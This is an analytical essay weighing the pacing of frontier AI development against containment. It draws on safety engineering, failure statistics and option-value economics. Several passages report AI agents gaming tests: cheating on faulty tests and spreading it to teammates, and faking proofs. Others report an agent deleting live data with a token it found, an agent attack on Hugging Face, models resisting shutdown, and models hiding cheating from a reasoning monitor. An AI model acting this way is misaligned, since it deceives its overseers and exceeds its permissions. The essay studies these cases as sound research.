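A company that slows down alone faces the same problem with its domestic rivals. Amodei is willing to adopt a 14-day wait unilaterally but proposes the 60 to 90 days as a law binding everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that this is morally wrong because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. But if one company's restraint lets another take its place, the delay may be very short. Agreements between companies could help, though Amodei notes that some would face legal obstacles without government support.

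Common rules raise the opposite suspicion, that they would protect the leading companies. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that a slower pace would also help those companies strategically. Amodei's September essay lends this some support, since it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up a commercial advantage.

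The effect on competition would depend on the rule. If every company may use 15 per cent of its computing power for research, a company with ten times as many computers can still use ten times as much. An absolute limit would hold back only the largest companies and let the rest catch up. Safety cases are more likely to favour incumbents, because a large company can more easily pay for lawyers, testers and auditors. A waiting period costs little to administer, and might not apply to a smaller company that has not reached the frontier.

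### Are the delays too short?

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he wrote that slowing to 50 km/h would not be enough and that the driver had to stop. After reading the second, he decided that Amodei was offering something closer to 85 km/h.

He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, a 14-day wait for each adds 84 days. This assumes no progress during the waits, but Anthropic's researchers would keep working with older models, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Lifland's estimate of two to four weeks also suggests a smaller gain, although it concerns different milestones.

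The 14 days are meant as a first step, and the agency in Amodei's proposed law could extend the longer period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland wants a much longer wait but still sees value in practising the method. But even the 60 to 90-day proposal does not meet Amodei's own standard. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period would add between two and five months. Of the measures it examined, only the compute cap comes close to a year, and Amodei has been less enthusiastic about that than about blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capability.

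The deeper disagreement is over whether a year or two would be enough. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland expects learning to build superintelligent AI safely to take many years of slower development. If he is right, none of the measures in the table would buy enough time, and they would mainly be useful as preparation for an international agreement.

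### What the time would have to be used for

Amodei wants companies to use the time to study how current models misbehave, correct the misbehavior before building stronger models, and let outside evaluators check the results. Westover would also use it to protect against theft by foreign governments and to improve the science of risk assessment, which would make safety cases more reliable. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting system of regulation.

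Safety research needs computing power as well as time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In one version, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. Among the allocation rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best reduced the chance by at most one more percentage point.

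That challenges the case for pacing, since it suggests that a company could get most of the benefit by doing more safety research at full speed. However, the regulator in Gan's model can delay each capability only up to a deadline, so the model doesn't test the long slowdown that Lifland wants. The result also depends on an assumption about how quickly safety research produces benefits, which nobody knows.

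Governments and the organisations that use or defend against AI would need the time too. Leicht points out that a new generation of models can arrive in less time than it takes to pass a bill, and that a freely available model may appear while defenders are still fixing the software flaws found by an earlier model of similar ability. A two-month delay might be long enough for a company to fix such a flaw or move its model weights to a safer system, but not for a small hospital to replace its old equipment.

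## How well do the engineering comparisons hold for AI?

Safeguards in chemical plants, reactors and railways work because engineers know what can go wrong, how long it takes, how often each safeguard fails and whether the failures are related. They also know how to stop the process safely, and the equipment doesn't try to defeat its safeguards. Among AI systems, these conditions mostly hold for the online pharmacy's agent, which can only read and merge customer records, but few of them hold for a general model that millions of people use for different purposes.

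### Knowing what can go wrong

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers developing a critical system such as an autopilot describe its environment, decide what the system has to do there, and look for circumstances in which it could cause harm. They write safety requirements only after that. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf gives an example for self-driving cars. The car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

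Writing that rule requires knowing that the software will drive a car. For the same reason, American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself.

The pharmacy can follow this process because its agent has few permissions and so could cause only a few kinds of harm. The developer of a general model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to run a waterworks. Nuclear engineers deal with an endless range of possible events by designing for the worst credible ones, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could draw up an adequate list for AI. Khlaaf likewise considers the risks of a general model intractable to assess unless someone first defines the conditions in which it is supposed to work.

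In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and procedures. For example, a weather forecast can be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots train for sudden changes. Accurate facial recognition can do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute people. Dobbe therefore suggests that safety-critical organisations often choose simpler models.

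That is sensible advice for a railway signalling system, but many companies buy an agent because it can do many things. They can still shorten the list of harms by restricting what the agent can access. Such restrictions don't help when the danger is what a user learns from the model, such as how to attack a computer network.

### Knowing how much time there is

The pharmacy can work out a process safety time, as a chemical plant does. If a wrong merge becomes dangerous only when the customer's next order is sent out, and the pharmacy holds every order for a day, its staff have a day to find the mistake.

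No such figure exists for agents in general. The failure at PocketOS took nine seconds, while the attack on Hugging Face took about four days. A new model may also work faster or find a shorter route to the same harm, so an old estimate can quickly become wrong.

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that operators can judge the state of a reactor core from a few readings of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. For a general agent, the number of commands per minute is a poor measure of danger, since one command can delete a database. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, warns that organisations may respond too slowly to make up for weak technical containment.

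### Two safeguards and a shared cause

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", though it does not expect them to be sufficient on their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds. That depends mostly on how independent the layers are.

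Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also defeats the other. The chance that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081

or about once in 925 times. The table shows how the result changes with the share of common causes and with a third safeguard of the same quality.

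| Safeguards | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1 per cent | 1 in 5,050 |
| Two | 10 per cent | 1 in 925 |
| Two | 50 per cent | 1 in 199 |
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three | 10 per cent, defeating all three | 1 in 999 |

If 10 per cent of failures are common to all the safeguards, adding a third safeguard barely helps. Reducing that share to 1 per cent makes two safeguards more than five times as effective.

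The pharmacy's checks can come fairly close to independence because a simple program that compares dates of birth and a cap that the database enforces share few weaknesses. Independence is much harder to achieve when one AI model checks another, since both may have learned from similar data. Bloomfield and Rushby think using different systems to check each other probably makes failures rarer, but nobody can say by how much. Even people and models tend to miss the same things, as the human testers and the automated reviewer did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

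### Many copies of one model

Khlaaf explains that hardware often fails at random, while software failures are systematic, meaning the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the conditions recur. A factory can protect itself against a worn pump by installing a second one, but running a second copy of a program doesn't protect against a bug because both copies contain it.

Suppose 1,000 companies use agents that run the same model, and each company has a serious failure about once every 1,000 days. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure each day. If they all have the same trigger, such as a faulty update, there are no failures for almost three years and then all 1,000 happen at once. The average is the same in both cases, but the developer's engineers and data recovery firms could handle one failure a day far more easily than 1,000 at once.

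Containment inside each company limits that company's loss but does not prevent many companies from failing at once. *SoK* warns of this risk when many operators of critical infrastructure depend on the same models, cloud services and suppliers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed computers around the world in 2024 and did not involve AI.

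### Cheating that spreads

Copies of one model don't always behave alike, because their answers are partly random and they see different information. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether seeing another agent cheat makes copies behave more alike.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed or report the problem, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

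In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted each piece. The system normally accepted code that passed the tests. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
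|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

If two agents each cheated 7 per cent of the time independently, both would cheat in about one case in 200. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat and copies it 94 per cent of the time, both cheat in about one case in 15. Anyone who tested the agents separately and multiplied the results would underestimate how often both cheat by a factor of about 13.

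The last row suggests that a barrier can block nearly every cheat and still not stop cheating from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measure. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop them from spreading.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, the share of all agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the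 warning came after the system had accepted the cheat.

Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was small (39 against 32 per cent). Regularly replacing agents with fresh ones may therefore be a useful form of containment.

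These experiments used one narrow kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

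Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody deliberately introduced it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One found a way to make an unproven statement trivially true, and the platform automatically added the fake proofs to a shared library. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24 per cent of the agents resisted, for instance by checking proofs and warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

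It is less clear how much imitation contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents probably found their shared message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid chose what each agent saw.

### Finding a safe state

Bloomfield and Rushby describe four conditions a system can be in. It may be working normally, contain an error, have stopped in a state that is safe or minimizes losses, or have caused a loss. Designers try to prevent each step toward a loss and to provide a way back.

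The pharmacy has a safe state. If the agent stops between two merges, every record is complete and the staff can carry on by hand. A general model has no single state that is safe for all its users. Switching it off may interrupt a poem for one customer and a payment for another. A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies. For widely used models, minimizing losses is therefore often a more realistic aim than safety.

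Restarting needs a plan as well, a step that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect, as Perez notes.

### Safeguards that the system can work against

Unlike steam in a boiler, an AI system can act to get around its safeguards. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, and ordinary agents sometimes work around an obstacle just to finish a task.

An agent can also try repeatedly. If two safeguards fail together once in 10,000 attempts, an agent that makes 17,600 attempts has an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The Hugging Face attack involved 17,600 actions, though most of them were not attempts of this kind. An agent that learns from each failure would have a higher chance.

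Training can also weaken a safeguard, whereas recalibrating a boiler's thermometer doesn't make the boiler's temperature harder to detect. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which a monitor read models' written reasoning and caught them cheating. When the researchers rewarded models for satisfying the monitor, heavily trained models kept cheating but hid their intention.

An AI agent that may attack its own safeguards calls for both safety and security methods, because security engineers are used to opponents who adapt. In 2023 Khlaaf argued that safety methods suited AI better, because they protect a system's surroundings from it, while security methods protect the system itself. That was a fair view of models that mostly produced text. For agents, narrow permissions are again the best protection, because they work however cleverly the agent reasons.

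### Measuring how often things fail

If a series of independent tests produces no failures, a useful rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95 per cent confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

If the pharmacy checks 600 randomly chosen merges and finds no mistakes, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 200 are wrong. It would need about 30,000 checks to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years.

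Aircraft makers can't do that either. They rely on understanding how each part works, on disciplined development and on long experience. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands AI models well enough to do the same. Developers instead use methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures), which give very low confidence. For critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby want different methods, not just more effort with the usual ones.

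The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Claude's 84 honest responses suggest only that it would cheat less than about 3.5 per cent of the time on similar problems. A tester who had watched gpt-5.6-luna only when it worked alone would have expected it to cheat 7 per cent of the time, but in a team it cheated 94 per cent of the time. A new version of the model would need new tests.

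*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, cites Leveson's view that the probability of an accident is unknowable. If that is right, "1 in 925" is no more trustworthy as a prediction than "1 in 10,000", though the calculation still shows why common causes of failure matter.

Some arguments don't need a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. Showing that the core doesn't contain enough of the right material is more convincing than calculating that such an explosion is unlikely.

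### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, October 2025) urges developers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the model as an untrusted component and surround it with outside monitors, partitions and fail-safe mechanisms. They consider it intractable to align a model whose workings nobody understands.

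Vaid's results support half of this. One label changed how most agents behaved, so the surroundings matter a lot. But Claude and the OpenAI models acted very differently on similar records, so the model matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that checking an AI system's work often requires more AI, which raises the problem of common causes again.

Dobbe is more optimistic about borrowing from other industries. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc presents the lessons of nuclear energy and aviation as readily available. *Unsafe at any AUC* favours Leveson's method but leaves open whether it will work as well for AI. It also partly answers Perrow's objection to safety devices, arguing that a new control helps if designers derive it from a model of the whole system but may only add complexity if they add it as an afterthought.

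*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI companies and some safety organisations of borrowing the vocabulary of nuclear safety without adopting its limits on risk. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which to accept. Nobody has made a comparable decision about the risks of AI.

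Khlaaf and Myers West also reject comparisons with nuclear weapons, because AI is not itself a weapon. This objection doesn't apply to comparisons with chemical plants, which aren't weapons either.

Both pairs of critics consider existential risk from AI speculative or remote, but they wrote before the events of 2026. Although the attack on Hugging Face was far from a takeover, it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as a distant concern.

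### Do speed limits avoid these problems?

Speed limits depend on some of the same assumptions. A railway can set a safe speed because it knows how quickly its trains brake. The pharmacy can choose a limit of 100 merges an hour because it knows roughly how much harm a wrong merge does. Any speed limit for an agent whose worst action is unknown would be a guess.

Limits on development have a harder problem. Reactor operators know the point at which the reaction becomes uncontrollable, but AI developers have no agreed unit for capability and no known threshold. They can measure computing power, but better methods may multiply what the same computers can achieve by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a fixed cap on computing power could allow about 12 times as much after two years, or somewhat less if the cap also slows the search for better methods.

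Enforcement can also fail through a common cause. If every company's auditors rely on the same logging software, one trick could fool all of them. Companies and governments may also try to evade a limit on development, even if no AI system does.

But slowing development, unlike most barriers, postpones unknown dangers as well as known ones. Someone still has to discover the unknown ones during the delay, or they will be just as harmful when they arrive.

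### Which lessons carry over

The principles of safety engineering are more useful for AI than its figures. An organisation that uses agents can adopt the principles now, but has to work out its own figures.

| Principle | Engineers' figure | What to find out for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on people only if they have time to act | About 20 minutes for an operator | How long staff take to notice and halt a staged failure |
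| Multiply failure rates only if failures are independent | Failure rates for each device | How many planted errors get past all the safeguards |
| Expect safeguards to get worse | Respond in half the time available | How well the safeguards work after each change of model |
| Remove the hazard where possible | None needed | Which permissions and data the agent can do without |

The pharmacy could test whether its safeguards are independent by planting 10,000 wrong merges in a copy of its records. If two safeguards each miss 1 in 100 and are independent, about one wrong merge will get past both. If 10 per cent of their failures have a common cause, about 11 will get past both. The developer of a general model would first have to choose which of the model's countless possible errors to plant.

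## When is containing failures the better choice, and when is slowing down?

A company whose agent can do only a few kinds of damage can test its safeguards and then rely on them. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a general model, so people have to choose between containment and slower development without knowing how well either would work. The choice depends partly on disputed facts about AI and partly on how to make decisions when a mistake may be permanent, a problem economists have studied since the 1970s.

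### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for containment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because companies first have to turn new methods into products and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

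Narayanan and Kapoor's essay distinguishes capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, but think organisations can still use narrow permissions, circuit breakers, audits and reversible actions to keep it from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They are much less hopeful that training could make it safe to give a system great power.

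They recommend that governments build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software makers who use AI to find flaws in their own products. Most of these measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Nonproliferation policies, which restrict who may build or obtain powerful models, could make matters worse by leaving everyone dependent on a few models. A flaw in one of them would then affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

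In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 arguably had all three.

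The second feature fits some dangers better than others. If a criminal misuses a model, a restriction on the company that made it falls on someone other than the criminal. But OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so a rule about how OpenAI tests its models would restrict the company responsible. The essay is mainly about misuse, and it appeared two months before that attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI can last. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. To hold capabilities back longer than that, governments would have to restrict those models and perhaps research itself. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather use those months to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids.

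They concede that governments have done little of this so far. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A fair comparison would therefore weigh resilience and restrictions as governments are likely to carry them out.

### The case for building brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes the opposite case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He says safe development depends on how quickly people learn to make AI safe, how well they can judge the remaining risk, and whether they can hold development back when the risk is too high. He especially wants people to have the option of holding it back, and he calls creating that option "building the brakes". If governments prepare early to monitor large computing centres and check new models,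 they can decide later whether to restrict them. They may not have time to prepare if they wait for clear evidence of danger.

Slowing down postpones the benefits of AI, and Carlsmith tries to estimate how much is lost. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 per cent annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligent AI would eliminate both, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He expects the first few years of delay to achieve this easily.

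In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now. On that basis, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He assumes that safe superintelligence would bring enormous benefits. If the benefits would be smaller, people would lose less by waiting.

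In both, how fast the risk falls matters most, though its starting level limits how far it can fall. Someone who estimates the total risk at 0.05 per cent can't expect any delay to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith himself criticises advocates who would insist on something like a formal proof of safety before development resumed, because waiting for it could do more harm than it prevents.

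Rivals may also refuse to slow down. Many people regard the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

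Suppose a government values a future that it leads at 100, a shared future at 75, a future that its rival leads at 50, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 and rushing is worth 50. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 20 and rushing is worth between 20 and 50, depending on who wins. The best choice is to do what the rival does. But if the government values a shared future at only 50, holding back is worth at most 45, less than the 50 from rushing, so it will rush even if the rival holds back. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will also rush.

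Carlsmith acknowledges other obstacles. Governments can track chips more easily than they can stop researchers from finding better methods, and better methods make any hidden chips more dangerous. International inspectors might need access to companies' secrets, which rival countries would be reluctant to share. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he worries that global controls would concentrate power.

### Which facts do they disagree about?

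The first disagreement is about how quickly capability turns into power. Organisations adopt AI cautiously where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of about 50 systems for predicting people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, used decades-old statistical techniques. But slow adoption only limits the power that people choose to hand over. At PocketOS, an agent found a token that let it delete the company's live data, which the company had not decided to allow. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

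The two sides also disagree about whether early failures will give enough warning. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts such a system with something important. Self-driving cars have developed somewhat like this over more than two decades. Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because regulators revoked its licence.

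This works only if the fault shows up in minor tasks and people respond to it. Testing agents one at a time would have missed most of the cheating in Vaid's experiments. A system that deliberately behaved well until it had more power would be even harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it. But recent models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. People also ignore clear warnings, as the designers of the Chernobyl reactor did for three years.

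Finally, they disagree about whether people could survive and recover from the worst failure, since resilience helps only if there is a society left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk in early 2025. Astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter.

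The asteroid comparison supports more research, but it also gives a reason to slow down. Companies keep building more capable models while researchers study the existing ones, whereas observing an asteroid doesn't bring it closer. If research can show whether the danger is real, it needs to do so before a dangerous system exists.

### What a mistake costs when nobody can undo it

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe because forecasters have no similar past events or precise model from which to estimate them. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a calculation can still show which assumptions would change the decision.

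Economists usually trace the theory to Arrow and Fisher (1974). *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* examines whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. If people build on the land, they can't restore it, but if they leave it alone, they can still build later. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, quasi-option value, which is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

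Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that the information is useful only if people can still postpone the project after learning it. This is the economic argument for Carlsmith's brakes, since discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if nobody can stop a company from building it.

The following invented example shows how containment changes the decision. A company can deploy an AI system now or one period later. If the system works, it produces a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault. In that case the total outcome is −100 if the harm is irreversible, or −15 if the company contains it. Deploying now is worth

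without containment: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−100) = −4

with containment: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−15) = 13

If the company learns by waiting whether the fault exists, it deploys only if the system is sound, and then for one period. That is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, with or without containment. If only use can reveal the fault, the company learns nothing by waiting. Deploying in the second period is then worth 5 with containment and −12 without it. Without containment, the company does better never to deploy, which is worth 0.

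| Choice | Irreversible harm | Contained harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −4 | 13 |
| Wait, and waiting reveals the fault | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, but only use reveals the fault | 0 | 5 |

With containment, deploying now is best whether or not the company would learn something by waiting. Without containment, the company should wait if it will learn something, and otherwise should not deploy at all. The quasi-option value, which is the difference between the two rows for waiting, is 8 without containment and 3 with it. So containment makes early knowledge of the fault less valuable, though still worth having.

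The figure of 3 also illustrates the point in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that the chance to learn strengthens the case for waiting, but other benefits can outweigh it. In this example, waiting gives up 10 units of benefit whenever the system is sound.

Even imperfect containment makes deploying now better than waiting and learning, as long as the outcome of a fault is no worse than −40. If the chance of a fault were 5 per cent instead of 20, deploying now would be worth 14 even without containment, compared with 9.5 for waiting.

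The delay, on the other hand, has to be productive. Suppose tests during the wait would find the fault with probability λ, and the company deploys if they find nothing. Without containment, waiting is worth

8 − 20 × (1 − λ)

This is positive only if the tests would find more than 60 per cent of faults. If nobody improves the tests during a delay of a few months, the company could end up no better off than if it had abandoned the system.

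Companies and the public may also reach different answers. If the company would bear only 20 of the 100 units of irreversible harm, deploying now has an expected value of 12 for the company but −4 for society, so the company will not wait. And if −100 stands for human extinction, an average over many such decisions is a poor guide, because extinction would rule out any later decisions.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

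*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that adopted it may then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen. The best policy in the model is to start with a few sectors and expand faster once the danger looks remote.

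How quickly people should grow confident that a technology is safe depends on how soon its harm would appear. If they initially see a 20 per cent chance of disaster, five years without one reduce that chance to about 2 per cent if a disaster would take two years to appear on average, but only to about 13 per cent if it would take ten.

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster may deserve slower adoption. This is because the damage from misuse increases with the technology's abilities, while a short delay barely reduces the total value of future benefits when those benefits are very large. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), this result holds when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If governments can't set separate taxes for each sector, keeping the technology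 out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may help.

The model assumes that people learn at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people instead discover harms only through use, faster adoption can be right even for someone who expects the technology to do more harm than good.

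Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period but has a 40 per cent chance of also causing damage of 30 per period, and that people can abandon it after one period. The first period has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2. It also reveals whether AI causes the damage, so people continue only if AI is safe, which makes the second period worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The trial is therefore worth 4 overall. More generally, Gans compares the best rate of adoption with and without a chance to learn. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

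| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Laboratory tests of an AI system may not show how people will respond to it. For example, students may lose motivation because AI can do their assignments. Releasing the system reveals such effects, but only after they have begun to do harm. Gans was mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, from which societies can partly recover, rather than AI that escapes human control.

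Fisher and Hanemann had raised the same issue about land. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site contains oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development is needed when only development can provide the information.

That is a crucial question for AI. In the two-period example, suppose the company first tries the system at a tenth of full scale, which is enough to reveal any fault. If the harm is also a tenth as large, the trial is worth

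0.8 × (1 + 10) + 0.2 × (−10) = 6.8

even though the harm is irreversible. But if the fault does its full damage at any scale, the trial is worth 8.8 − 20 = −11.2. The online pharmacy's wrong merges are of the first kind, because a small batch contains few of them. A model that can escape and copy itself may be of the second kind, because one escape could be enough.

Learning about a system in a laboratory is not always safe either. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test. Testing the most capable systems is a form of use, so it also needs containment.

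### What two models of 2026 assume

In Gan's economic model, moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 51 per cent. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

In both cases the reduction is really the same. The model calculates the probability of catastrophe, P, from the total hazard over the period, H:

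P = 1 − e^(−H)

Lowering the risk from 75 to 51 per cent cuts H by about half, and so does lowering it from 25 to 14 per cent. The result therefore mostly reflects how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, and is little evidence of how dangerous AI is. Gan bases that assumption on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, interpreting it to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates.

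The totals also depend on the assumptions that there is only one company and that 18 months pass between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that, in the words of Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), "dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The danger is assumed to end then, perhaps because an AI that is still under control helps to make its successors safe. If it didn't end, early safety research would still help, but the totals would be different.

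In the model, slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to the dangers of the current level for longer. On balance, in the main case, moving a unit of computing power to safety from capability research reduces the hazard 25 per cent more than moving one from customers. Customers still lose less for the same reduction in hazard when the computing power comes from them, because a slowdown also delays the date when they receive computing power no longer needed for research.

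That conclusion reverses if capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of the company's computing power, compared with 50 per cent in the main case. Gan notes that at least 73 per cent of one leading company's spending on computing in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If most of that was capability research, slowing down would be the cheaper way to improve safety.

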